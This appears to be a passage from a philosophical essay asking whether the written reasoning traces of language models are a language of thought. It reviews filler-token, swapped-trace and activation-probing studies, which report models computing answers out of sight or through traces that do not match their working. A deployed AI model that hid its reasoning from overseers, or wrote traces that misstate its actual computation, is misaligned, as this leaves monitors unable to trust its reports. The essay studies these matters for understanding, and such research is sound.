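The difference matters for the language of thought because Fodor did not think the symbols of thought were English. If a model reasoned in a private code with the right structure, its tokens would resemble Mentalese more closely than an English trace does. On the no-content thesis, the tokens are not symbols at all.

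| Test | If the tokens are a private code | If the tokens have no content |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Passes, though English is no guide to what the content is | Fails |
| Structure | Open: the shifted numerals combine like ordinary ones, but a code could also give a whole sentence one indivisible meaning | Fails, as there are no meanings to combine |
| Processing | Open, and English grammar is no guide to the answer | At most a sensitivity to form, with no inference from one content to another |
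| Cause | Can pass | Can pass, for instance through the number of tokens |
| Attitude | Can pass, but reading the sentences won't reveal what the model believes | Fails |

### What rows of dots can do

The clearest case of tokens without content is filler, such as a row of dots that is the same for every problem. Filler carries no information about any problem, so if a model answers better after it, the filler's meaning can't be the reason.

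Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a four-layer transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three strings qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in zero. With twelve strings on the list, a model that had to answer at once got 66 per cent right, which was close to guessing. A model that first went through a row of dots got 100 per cent. Pfau and colleagues suggest that the network could add up one pair of strings at each dot, look in the next layer for a third string that cancels the sum, and check at the answer position whether any dot found one.

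The models learned this only when half of their training examples spelled out the pair sums, in a form where no sum depended on another. On a slightly longer version of the task, models trained on dots alone reached about 71 per cent accuracy, no better than models that answered at once. Training on written solutions whose steps built on one another did not carry over to dots. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did no better on standard tests when given filler tokens.

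Some newer models do gain from filler tokens without being trained to use them. Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45 to 51 per cent on fairly easy competition mathematics when the model could not write out its reasoning. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Opus 4.5 rose from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent on four-digit multiplication. Gemini 3 Flash gained about 11 points on the arithmetic, while GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B showed no significant gain on either task. Some of the benefit may not come from extra work on the question, since in one experiment with Qwen the gain remained when the researchers prevented the filler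 positions from attending to the question.

In other cases the model clearly works on the question during the filler. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large openly available model, from 31 to 61 per cent on small systems of equations. They could read intermediate values from the activations at the filler positions. On questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, they also replaced the cached activations at the filler positions with activations from a question about a different fact. The correct answer to the other question then rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of likely tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases.

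This fits the whiteboard analogy poorly. A person who filled the board with dots would gain nothing after a reset, because the dots would remind them of nothing, whereas a model gains because later passes can read the activations at each dot. Levy and colleagues can reply that those activations can be recomputed from the tokens, and they acknowledge that each extra token adds a little capacity, whichever token it is. But then the row of dots is a state only in the sense that it determines the activations, which contain all the useful intermediate results.

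Unlike written steps, dots allow more parallel computation but not longer serial computation, because a dot cannot carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens stays within TC⁰, the same upper limit as without filler, although filler probably lets it solve more problems within that class. Given the argument from serial depth, the no-content thesis can't be true of a trace through which a model carries out a long serial computation.

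### Mazes with the wrong traces

Unlike a row of dots, the tokens in a reasoning trace differ from one problem to the next. To find out whether their content matters, researchers need traces that a program can check, which rules out most ordinary English. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30-by-30 grid and paired with the working of a standard search algorithm, A*. A* explores outward from the start and always extends the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Its trace consists of lines such as "create 3 4 c5 c7", which lists cell (3, 4) as a candidate, five steps from the start and an estimated seven from the goal. A "close" line marks a cell as explored.

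A model trained only on solutions found a correct path in 10.0 per cent of new mazes. A model trained to write A* traces first found one in 79.9 per cent, and 97.7 per cent of those successes had an entirely valid trace. A third model was trained on swapped traces, in which each maze was paired with the trace of a different maze, so the traces had the right form but no connection with the problem. It found a correct path in 83.3 per cent of new mazes without ever producing a valid trace. On cave-like mazes with loops, training on swapped traces led to a correct path in 89.1 per cent of cases, against 56.2 per cent for training on correct traces.

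Accuracy fell when only some of the traces were swapped, but recovered as the swapped share approached 100 per cent, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions did not repair the traces either. In the model for cave-like mazes, it raised accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

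The experiment shows that traces with no content about the problem can help a great deal. It is unclear how the swapped model finds its paths, but thousands of irrelevant tokens may give it positions at which to compute, as dots do. The result is weaker evidence about the model that learned from correct traces. A single illegal line makes a trace invalid, and these traces often run to thousands of tokens, so it is extremely unlikely that 97.7 per cent of them would be valid if the lines did not track the maze. Two models can reach similar accuracy even if only one of them relies on the content of its trace.

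### Correct answers and invalid derivations

A later experiment by an overlapping group of researchers supports this reading, using arithmetic instead of mazes. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models of 124 million parameters on synthetic word problems, such as how many organs the animals in a salt marsh have. Each step of a trace defines one quantity, gives it a letter and computes it from earlier ones, with all arithmetic modulo 23. The program that generates the problems also determines which quantities each step should use, so the whole derivation can be checked. The models were trained on problems of up to 15 operations and tested on problems of up to 23.

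| Training traces | Accuracy at 15 operations | Accuracy at 20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| From a different problem | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| None | 24.7% | 18.0% |

Here the swapped traces did slightly worse than no trace at all, and on the longer problems both scored near 15 per cent, which a program could get by always answering zero. The scrambled traces never passed the check but did better, unsurprisingly, since they kept the right names and numbers, though jumbled, and left the later sentences intact. The swapped model answered nearly every problem of up to four operations correctly, but problems that short don't require a trace. We don't know why swapped traces help with mazes but not with arithmetic. The arithmetic result is what one would expect if the model had to carry each value forward in the tokens.

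Even the model that learned only from correct traces sometimes reached correct answers through invalid ones. The trace was invalid for 0.5 per cent of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5 per cent at 20 and 31.6 per cent at 23. At 23 operations, about half of the invalid traces contained errors that a reader could find only by comparing the trace with the problem. Most of these traces used the wrong quantity in some step.

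A step can use the wrong quantity and still reach the right answer. In one problem, the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of salivary glands in each manatee are both 21, so a step that confused them would still give the right result. Luck also explains part of the 31.6 per cent of right answers that lacked a valid trace. At 23 operations, the model gave a right answer with a valid trace on 1,626 of 4,096 problems. It was also right on 750 of the rest, or about 30 per cent, only twice the rate it would get by always answering zero. The remainder could come from harmless errors like the one about manatees, or from computation that the trace leaves out, and these figures alone can't show how much each contributes.

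An invalid trace is also weak evidence that the tokens lack content. A sentence must mean something to be false, and using the number of manatees in place of the number of salivary glands is a mistake only if the symbols stand for those things. The content test requires a difference between correct and incorrect use, so we should expect some invalid steps from a system whose tokens have meanings.

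### The objection to calling it thinking

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group at Arizona State University ran the maze experiments, draws a broader conclusion with Valmeekam and other colleagues in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that there is little evidence for treating the tokens as thoughts and that doing so gives users false confidence. They recommend that researchers stop looking in the tokens for meanings a user could rely on, and that trust in an answer come from checking it.

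Their claim is more modest than the title suggests. They hold that the tokens "don't necessarily have to have any interpretable meaning", and accept that some traces may be readable, perhaps because the training data contains similar human reasoning. They exclude calls to outside tools, which must make sense to the tool. They also propose an alternative, which they call speculative. For a task T, there may be some extra text PA that makes the model more likely to solve T when added to the prompt, and training may teach a model to write such text for itself. This definition doesn't require PA to be readable. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati compared the process to mumbling words to jog one's memory, where it hardly matters what the words are. This account is compatible with either thesis, because text could make a solution more likely by encoding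 partial results or just by being there.

One of Kambhampati and colleagues' examples is the word "aha", which DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 had begun to write in the middle of solutions, as though it had had an insight. They object that the model has no internal state for the word to express, and that the only change to the next forward pass is one more token of input. But if Levy and colleagues are right that the token sequence is the state, then adding "aha" changes the state, and what matters is how it affects later passes. The word would play part of the role it plays in people if it regularly led the model to drop a failing approach, but it would be a mannerism if anything could follow it.

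Kambhampati and colleagues also ask whether a trace leads logically to the solution, beyond merely changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow. But a trace that leads there logically also works by changing those probabilities. A model that reasoned flawlessly about Ann, Bo and Cy would give more probability to "Cy" because of the earlier sentences. The important question is whether the probabilities change in the way the meanings of those sentences would require.

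### From small models to large ones

Puduppully and colleagues warn that their models are small and synthetic, and that their results should not be directly extrapolated to frontier systems. Quanta Magazine reports that every researcher it interviewed accepted a similar caution about negative findings on reasoning. But the maze group repeated its comparison on Qwen3 8B, which had already learned from ordinary text, and got largely consistent results. So swapped traces can also help models that were not trained from scratch on the task.

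A network trained only on maze traces has also had no chance to learn what English words mean, so its behaviour can't tell us whether a model trained on human writing keeps to their meanings. The earlier argument that pretraining favours the ordinary senses of words applies here, and Levy and colleagues accept much of it. They suggest that an elaborate encoding might go against the training data or require extra computation, as the shifted Catalan function does by subtracting and adding ten at every step. Pretraining may therefore make models more likely to represent their state in a way that fits the ordinary meaning of the text.

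The Catalan example shows that a private code is possible, but not that any model uses one. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) goes further by introducing abstract tokens with no English reading and training a model to reason in them. But that training aimed to produce such a code, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on answers doesn't. Kambhampati and colleagues expect that long training on answers alone could still gradually pull words away from their usual meanings.

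When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations in writing, Brauer and colleagues found each intermediate value in its activations just before the model wrote that value down. This result doesn't rule out a private code, because their method translates activations into the tokens the model is likely to produce. It would find "24" in a model about to write "24", whatever the numeral stood for. A better test would change one written number and check whether the later steps change as ordinary arithmetic requires.

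### Inherited meaning

Externalism about reference may offer a quicker argument that the tokens have their ordinary meaning. Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on its history outside the speaker's head. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) applies this view to language models. In its example, Lucy picks up the name "Peano" from people who use it for the mathematician. She has never met him, and the one thing she believes about him is false, but she still refers to him when she uses the name. Likewise, a model learns from text whose words have histories of use, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough to connect the model's words with the world.

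*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that a model may lack Lucy's intention to use the name for the same person as the people she learned it from. On the standard account of how names pass between speakers, that intention preserves the name's reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) allows that inheritance explains how a model's words may be connected with earlier human uses, but holds that it leaves something underdescribed.

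Inherited meaning could make the sentences of a trace true or false without making them the symbols the model thinks with, because the content test also depends on how the model uses the words. If a word keeps its public meaning however the speaker uses it, then "24" on the shifted list still means twenty-four, though the function uses it as fourteen. Similarly, a spy who says "the weather is fine in Lisbon" as a signal to begin has said something about Lisbon, even though its weather plays no part in the plan.

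Many symbols in a trace have no meaning to inherit from English. "Ann" in a puzzle names no particular person, and any reference the name has comes from the person who wrote the puzzle. In the word problems about manatees, a trace begins by calling some quantity w, and in the next problem w stands for something else. The letter's meaning can come only from that definition and from how the model then uses it.

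## The view that the symbols are in the hidden activations

When a trace calls some quantity w, the model converts the letter into a vector, as it does every other token, and then works only with numbers until it computes the probabilities for the next token. This suggests that a reasoning model thinks in its activations, and that the written sentences only express its thoughts or trigger new ones.

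Fodor gave a similar account of human speech. A speaker puts a Mentalese thought into English, and a listener who understands the English forms a Mentalese sentence with the same content. "So Ann is taller than Cy" would then be like a remark someone makes while solving a puzzle. The remark may help them later, as a note would, but it isn't the thinking itself.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes experiments from 2025 that fit this account well. Researchers mapped the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, turned particular prompts into answers. They described these steps in terms of features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. When the model composed rhyming verse, features for the rhyming word became active before it wrote the line ending in that word. A concept also activated the same core features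 in English, French and Chinese, and language-specific parts of the network handled only the final translation into words.

To form a language of thought, concepts that are active before the model writes the words must also combine as words do in a sentence. An old argument from ambiguity is meant to show that something behind the words has this structure.

### A sentence with two readings

Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy are the nurses on a ward, and a trace contains the sentence "Every nurse saw a patient". On the single-patient reading, there is one patient whom all three nurses saw. On the looser reading, each nurse saw some patient or other, and Ann's patient may not have been Bo's. Logicians express the difference by the order of the quantifiers:

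- Single patient: ∃y (Patient(y) ∧ ∀x (Nurse(x) → Saw(x, y)))
- Looser: ∀x (Nurse(x) → ∃y (Patient(y) ∧ Saw(x, y)))

The argument then goes as follows.

1. The tokens of "Every nurse saw a patient" are the same on both readings.
2. The inference "So Ann and Bo saw the same patient" is valid on the single-patient reading and invalid on the looser one.
3. A model that reasons well must draw the inference in one case and not in the other. Its processing must therefore distinguish the readings, which the tokens of the sentence do not.
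4. The readings contain the same concepts and differ only in how these combine. The structure that guides the inference must therefore lie in whatever reads the tokens, and in a language model that means the activations.

The psychologist Steven Pinker used ambiguity to argue for a language of thought in people. One might object that the nurse sentence isn't really ambiguous, since the looser reading is true whenever the single-patient reading is, but other examples avoid this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity considers someone who concludes from "All bachelors are necessarily unmarried" and "Adam was a bachelor" that Adam was necessarily unmarried. The first premise is true if it means that nobody could be a married bachelor, but the conclusion follows only if that premise means that each bachelor could never have married.

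Vicente and Martínez-Manrique's *Semantic Underdetermination and the Cognitive Uses of Language* examines a more general version, on which most sentences have no definite meaning on their own. For example, "Ann is taller than Bo" doesn't settle whether the two are wearing shoes. If thought needs a precise medium, natural language looks unsuitable. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique suggest that language serves thought as a specialised tool, and that its imprecision does no harm in that role.

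The fourth step of the argument is the weakest. Suppose one number among the activations is 1 when the model takes the single-patient reading and 0 when it takes the looser one. That number would distinguish the readings, but it would have no more structure than the lamp that lights when Ann is taller than Bo. The tokens would supply the words, and the number would settle how they combine. Similarly, in Harman's account of thinking in English, the thinker uses a sentence together with a grammatical analysis of it. *On Ambiguity and Two Arguments from Ambiguity* (Pehar 2005) relies mainly on Harman in criticising Pinker. So the argument shows that the tokens of a sentence are not the whole vehicle, but it doesn't show that the activations contain a second, complete sentence.

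A defender of written thought can also argue that something can disambiguate a symbol without containing the thought. In a computer's memory, the pattern 01000001 is the number 65 to one program and the letter A to another. The pattern alone doesn't determine which it is, but the data are still in memory, not in the processor. Likewise, the activations might determine how the model interprets a sentence while the sentence remains the symbol.

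This reply is stronger for a transformer than for a person. A person can say "Every nurse saw a patient" in the same conversation and mean either thing. A transformer's forward pass is deterministic, so the same complete sequence of tokens always produces the same activations, apart from rounding differences. A model can therefore take the sentence in two ways only if the earlier text differs, for example by mentioning an outbreak that began with one patient. If the earlier text doesn't settle the reading, the activations may not settle it either. The program might then sample "So Ann and Bo saw the same patient", which would commit the text to a reading that no earlier state had selected.

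But if the activations do settle the reading and no sentence states it, the answer depends on a premise carried by the activations. Fodor's rule is that such a premise needs an explicit vehicle, so part of the thought would be outside the text. To test for this, an experimenter could copy the activations at the nurse sentence from a run whose context favours one reading into a run whose context favours the other, then check whether the next inference changes.

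### What the cache adds to the words

The test would work only if later passes use what earlier passes computed, and they do so through attention. At every layer and position, the model computes a key vector and a value vector, which are stored in the cache. A later position computes a query, compares it with the keys, and takes in a mixture of the values, with more weight on those whose keys match the query. When the model attends to the full stop after "Bo is taller than Cy", it therefore gets vectors that many layers have already processed.

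These vectors aren't redundant, even though, as Levy and colleagues point out, the model could recompute them from the tokens. A number determines its prime factors, but someone who has written "89 × 97" beside 8,633 has the factors available without having to work them out again.

The tokens also determine the activations only when the model's weights are fixed. The words "Mozart's age at death" don't include the number 35, which the weights must supply. The activations that Brauer and colleagues copied between questions likewise carried information that the rows of dots did not, and a different model reading the same dots would compute different activations. This fits a distinction in Chalmers's paper on propositional interpretability. He places dispositional attitudes, such as a standing belief that Paris is the capital of France, in a network's weights. He places occurrent attitudes,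 which are active at a given moment and are the kind Fodor's theory is about, in its activations.

The claim that only tokens persist also depends on which record one keeps. The software can delete the cache and rebuild it from the tokens, but it can also keep the cache, discard every token except the newest, and continue generating in exactly the same way. Persistence therefore doesn't favour the tokens, whose real advantage is the serial depth they add.

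### Whether activations represent anything

Activations could carry all this information and still not be about anything. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that they are. They take five conditions from the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet each one:

- The internal states carry information about the world.
- They cause the system's behaviour.
- They do so in patterns that resemble ordinary reasoning.
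- The relations among them mirror relations among the things they represent.
- They came about through a process of selection.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and it was wrong in only 1.7 per cent of cases. But the activations might have contained just a record of the moves, from which the probe computed the board. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations so that the probe's prediction for a square would change. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even when no legal game could produce that position.

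Goldstein and Levinstein cite further experiments to support the other conditions. In one, researchers showed the language model GPT-3 small grids of numbers with labels for one or two directions. The model could name the remaining directions, even when the researchers rotated the grids. The evidence is most mixed for the condition about ordinary reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that Othello-GPT may choose its moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones, and that GPT-4o failed on simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle. They think a system can satisfy such conditions to varying degrees.

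One objection is that if training selects a state because it helps to predict the next token, the state's function might be to track something about the text rather than the world. Millière and Buckner accept that this kind of training gives models representations of grammar, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. But they say that, on the face of it, the training is unsuited to producing states with the function of representing things outside language. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model may represent the world as a means to predicting text about it. Othello-GPT is a poor example of this, because the moves completely determine the state of the board, which is therefore also a fact about the text. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello are a kind of language.

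Later training may give a stronger answer. Millière and Buckner cite an argument that fine-tuning on human preferences can select states for tracking the world, and rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems might likewise select states for tracking quantities. The objection also matters less for the puzzle about Ann, Bo and Cy. Their heights exist only in the text, so a model needs only to track what the puzzle says to represent them.

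### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

If activations do represent things, those representations may or may not have constituents. An activation vector may have thousands of parts, but Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a part is a constituent only if it has a meaning of its own. On their account, a representation spread over many units could be either complex or simple, because the spread concerns only how the network realises it.

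They therefore pose a dilemma for network theories of the mind. If a theory posits such constituents, and processes that respond to them, it merely describes the hardware of a classical system. If it does without them, it can't explain systematicity, which they take to be a psychological law. The way out that matters for language models is for a network to have constituents that its computation can use but that aren't separate pieces.

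### Two people in four numbers

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, set out a general way to encode symbolic structures in activations. He began the work as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He represents each role in a structure, and each filler that occupies a role, by a vector. To bind a filler to its role, the network multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives their tensor product, written with ⊗. The network then adds up the tensor products for all the roles.

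To represent "Ann is taller than Bo", let Ann be (2, 1) and Bo be (1, 3). Let the taller role be (1, 1) and the shorter role (1, −1). Then:

- Ann ⊗ taller = (2, 2, 1, 1)
- Bo ⊗ shorter = (1, −1, 3, −3)
- The sum, which represents the whole sentence, is (3, 1, 4, −2).

The same method gives (3, −1, 4, 2) for "Bo is taller than Ann". Adding the vectors for Ann and Bo would give (3, 4) for both sentences, so the sum would not distinguish them.

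The network can also recover who fills each role. It splits the sentence vector into the pairs (3, 1) and (4, −2), multiplies each pair by the role vector entry by entry, adds the two products, and divides by 2, the role vector's squared length. For the taller role this gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which is Ann. For the shorter role it gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3, which is Bo. The recovery is exact as long as the structure doesn't exceed the network's capacity. Role vectors of two numbers can keep only two roles fully separate, so a third role would need longer vectors or cause interference.

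A network can even draw the inference about Cy in this format. If Cy is (0, 2), then "Bo is taller than Cy" is (1, 1, 5, 1). A fixed calculation can take the taller part of the first sentence, (2, 2, 1, 1), and the shorter part of the second, (0, 0, 2, −2), and add them. The result, (2, 2, 3, −1), is the vector for "Ann is taller than Cy". The same calculation works for any names, and it can compute the conclusion directly from the two sentence vectors without producing a separate vector for anyone. The network would still need to check that the shorter person in the first sentence is the taller person in the second, for instance by subtracting one from the other and testing for zero.

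### Whether such constituents count

In their 1990 reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin allowed that distributed representations might have constituents "in an extended sense". A classical constituent, however, must be physically present whenever the complex representation is. The vector (2, 1) doesn't occur in (3, 1, 4, −2), but the network can calculate it from those numbers. Classical theory explains inference by operations that respond to constituents, and Fodor and McLaughlin argued that this explanation doesn't work when the constituents aren't present. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor argued that Smolensky's proposal still failed.

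The worked inference about Cy gives some reason to doubt the reply. Swapping two names changes the result as it should, because the arithmetic depends on who fills which role. Chalmers and others have argued that networks can perform such structure-sensitive computations, and so can explain systematicity without merely implementing a classical system. Murat Aydede takes a third position, regarding this kind of structure as another physical way of having constituents, so that a network that uses it might count as manipulating Mentalese. But the calculation doesn't meet the demand for a law. Networks don't have to use tensor products, so a theory that only permits them still needs an account of learning to explain why they would appear.

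Unlike Smolensky's example, a transformer keeps the token positions separate, so a sentence is a row of vectors, with one at "Ann" and another at "Bo". By Fodor and McLaughlin's standard, the row has physically present parts. But the information in the vectors doesn't stay separate. After a few layers, the vector at "Bo" also contains information about Ann and the comparison, and the vector at the full stop may represent the entire sentence.

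Chalmers distinguishes a representational sense of "language of thought" from Fodor's computational sense, and a model whose vectors blend in this way could still have a language of thought in the first sense but not the second. Chalmers also denies that a network of this kind merely implements a classical system. One program is usually said to implement another if it carries out the same procedure in finer detail, with the same inputs and outputs. A network can take representations apart and recombine them, but Chalmers regards these operations as a tiny subset of what it does, and he thinks the success of deep learning is strong evidence that the rest are essential. A follower of Fodor could still ask whether the small subset produces valid inferences. Chalmers's argument concerns networks in general, so it doesn't settle which operations a network uses to make a particular inference.

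Neuroscience may not offer much support for the computational version either. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that what we know about the nervous system rules out the classical hypothesis. He finds good evidence only for a fairly narrow, nonclassical version, which covers something close to the silent speech that people notice in themselves. If he is right, Fodor's picture of a hidden code behind all speech is a doubtful model even for people.

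### The six marks, applied to activations

Millière and Buckner review the evidence that trained networks have learned structured representations. Researchers have found that language models link an entity to its attribute using "binding ID" vectors. Given "Ann lives in Rome and Bo lives in Oslo", a model would add one such vector to its representations of Ann and Rome, and a different one to those of Bo and Oslo, so that it can match the pairs later. In a 2025 experiment on artificial data, transformers learned to bind variables to values by using part of their vector space as an addressable memory. Another 2025 study, also on an artificial task, found that some attention heads (separate units of the attention operation) specialized in particular operations, such as retrieving the arguments of a function.

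These findings support role-filler independence, because the tag that links Ann to Rome is separate from Ann and from Rome. They support predicate-argument structure less fully. A shared tag shows that two things belong together, which is enough for a person and a city, but for "taller than" the model also has to represent which of the two people is taller. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention the "reversal curse", which is contrary evidence: a model that has learned "A is B" fails to apply "B is A". This failure affects facts learned in training, and models do much better with statements in the prompt, so it counts more against the structure of the weights than against that of the activations.

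Activations have discrete constituents in the sense that positions are separate, but the contents within each position blend. There is good evidence that activations have abstract content, since some features are active for the same concept in three languages. The evidence for logical operators is weaker. Chalmers points out in his interpretability paper that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A list of active features doesn't distinguish the two, so evidence about which concepts are active isn't enough to establish which proposition the system represents.

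Inferential promiscuity, as originally worded, requires inference without the help of natural language, so it favours activations over text. Claude 3.5 Haiku, though it had learned from language, answered some factual questions by combining separately stored facts internally, without writing down the intermediate step.

### One model reasoning in eleven languages

If text only expresses thoughts, the same model should think in much the same way whichever language it writes in. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, comparing latent reasoning, which takes place in activations and not in written steps, across languages. They used versions of the Chinese model Qwen with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The problems were 250 school mathematics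 questions and a harder set from an American competition, each in the same eleven languages. A short prefix in the language of the problem steered the model to write its trace in that language.

Liu and colleagues then cut off each trace at regular points, from none of its sentences to all of them, and made the model answer immediately. They combined the results into a score:

LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) · (1 − g(r)) dr

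Here r is the fraction of the trace shown to the model, a(r) is the model's accuracy at that point, and g(r) is the share of its correct answers that already appeared in the visible text. If the model were right 60 per cent of the time at some value of r, and a quarter of those correct answers had already appeared in the text, that value would contribute 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The table gives the largest model's scores for six of the languages.

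| Language | School problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| French | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Thai | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Chinese | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Swahili | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Telugu | 0.30 | 0.00 |

In English, French and Chinese, the model solved about a fifth of the school problems on its first attempt with none of the trace visible. The results don't support a conclusion as strong as Liu and colleagues', that the written steps mainly bring out an answer the model has already computed. Accuracy rose steadily as more of the trace became visible, and many of the gains came before the text contained the answer, so the written steps were contributing something. The model may also have computed the answer only when it was forced to give one. On the competition problems, it rarely got the answer before writing it.

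Some of the early answers may also have come from memory. The researchers took questions that the model could answer without a trace and changed one number in each to change the correct answer. In roughly 30 per cent of cases the model still gave the old answer. That figure slightly overstates the problem, because about a tenth of the edits did not change the correct answer. When the researchers reworded the questions instead, the model's accuracy was usually above 70 per cent.

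They also compared the model's activations across languages. They used the logit lens, which treats the activations at each layer as if they were the final output, to see which tokens each layer favoured. The correct answer rose through the ranking in a similar way in all eleven languages. They then measured how closely the activations for each language matched those for the same problem in English. German, Chinese and Russian were close to English, while Japanese and Telugu were less so. For German, the match was nearly as close on problems the model got wrong as on those it got right, which suggests that the similarity didn't come just from reaching the same answer.

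Liu and colleagues interpret this as an English-centred pathway for latent reasoning, at least for the languages with the most training data. This is weaker than the claim that the model thinks in English. They used the logit lens to look for a numeral that is the same in every language, so it could not reveal what the other steps were. Activations for other languages might also resemble those for English because they all use a shared inner code that English, the main training language, did most to shape. On either interpretation, a model that writes a German trace is probably not thinking purely in German.

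The differences in accuracy are harder for the activation view to explain. Averaged over all the cuts, the largest model's accuracy on the school problems was 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili. If the text only expressed thoughts, one might expect its language to matter less. But the problems were in Swahili too, so the model may have understood them less well, and the design can't separate this from an effect of the trace's language. A better test would keep the problem in English and change only the language of the trace.

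## How a chain of thought compares with human inner speech

If a model thinks in its activations, we still need to explain why writing words down helps it so much. Human inner speech, the silent self-talk many people report when doing sums or planning a journey, raises a similar question. Drawing on this similarity, the fourth view holds that a trace supports a model's thinking, as inner speech may support a person's, without being the medium in which the thinking happens.

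### Speech, thought or tool

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) defines inner speech as a mental phenomenon that is linked to a natural language and that people can often observe in themselves. This leaves open whether it is really speech. Gregory, in *Introduction to the Symposium on Inner Speech*, asks readers to produce "I think, therefore I am" silently and then consider whether they said anything true. If inner speech consists only of imagined sounds, they did not, because an imagined sound can be accurate or inaccurate but not true or false. Those who think it is real speech reply that people use it to make assertions and ask themselves questions.

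This question hardly arises for a trace, because a trace consists of actual words in a computer's memory and doesn't represent any sounds. In this respect it is more like private speech, the psychologists' term for talking to oneself aloud.

Philosophers also disagree about how inner speech is related to thought. Anyone who accepts Fodor's theory will probably say that inner speech only expresses Mentalese thoughts. Christopher Gauker argues instead that all conceptual thought takes place in inner speech, by which he means brain states that are tokens of a natural language. Peter Carruthers once held that people think consciously in natural language, but he now argues that thoughts are always unconscious and that people infer them from inner speech.

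Many researchers regard inner speech mainly as a tool. In Alan Baddeley's theory of working memory, people remember a series of numbers by silently repeating it, because their memory of its sound would otherwise fade. Other researchers emphasise that people use inner speech to direct their own attention, much as they use ordinary speech to direct other people's. Psychologists also have evidence that it helps with planning, switching between tasks and resisting impulses, though people can do all of these without it.

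It is hard to distinguish a tool for thinking from a medium of thought. Keith Frankish describes someone deciding whether to go to a party with colleagues. They ask themselves what it will be like, which brings to mind earlier parties and a prediction that an annoying colleague called Henry will come. They tell themselves that Henry will probably be there, which prompts a judgement of how tiring that would be, and they decide not to go. Frankish counts the silent sentences as part of the thinking, because each one gives automatic processes a smaller problem to solve.

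Wade Munroe considers mental arithmetic, in which a person might carry a six and keep repeating "six" until they need it. On Baddeley's theory, working memory stores only the sound, so the person has to interpret it as the number six again before using it. Munroe concludes that inner speech is essential to such reasoning, but not that it is part of the reasoning.

Both descriptions could fit a reasoning model. The token "6" carries a digit from one forward pass to a later one, whose layers have to interpret it. If interpreting it means producing another representation with the same content, the token is like a note that reminds someone of a thought. If it only means responding to the token correctly, then the symbols on Fodor's tape need interpreting too, and the token could be part of the thinking just as they are. So, because a tool can be indispensable, the argument from serial depth doesn't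 refute the fourth view.

Introspection can't show whether people think in words. Edouard Machery pointed out in 2005 that this is a question about the vehicles of thought, to which introspection gives no access. Someone who notices the words "Henry will be there" learns something about what they are thinking, but not whether the thought is carried by an English sentence or by a Mentalese sentence accompanied by imagined sounds. By contrast, anyone with access to a model's trace can see exactly which tokens it generated, but not what content they have for the model or whether its reasoning depends on that content.

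### From conversation to a single word

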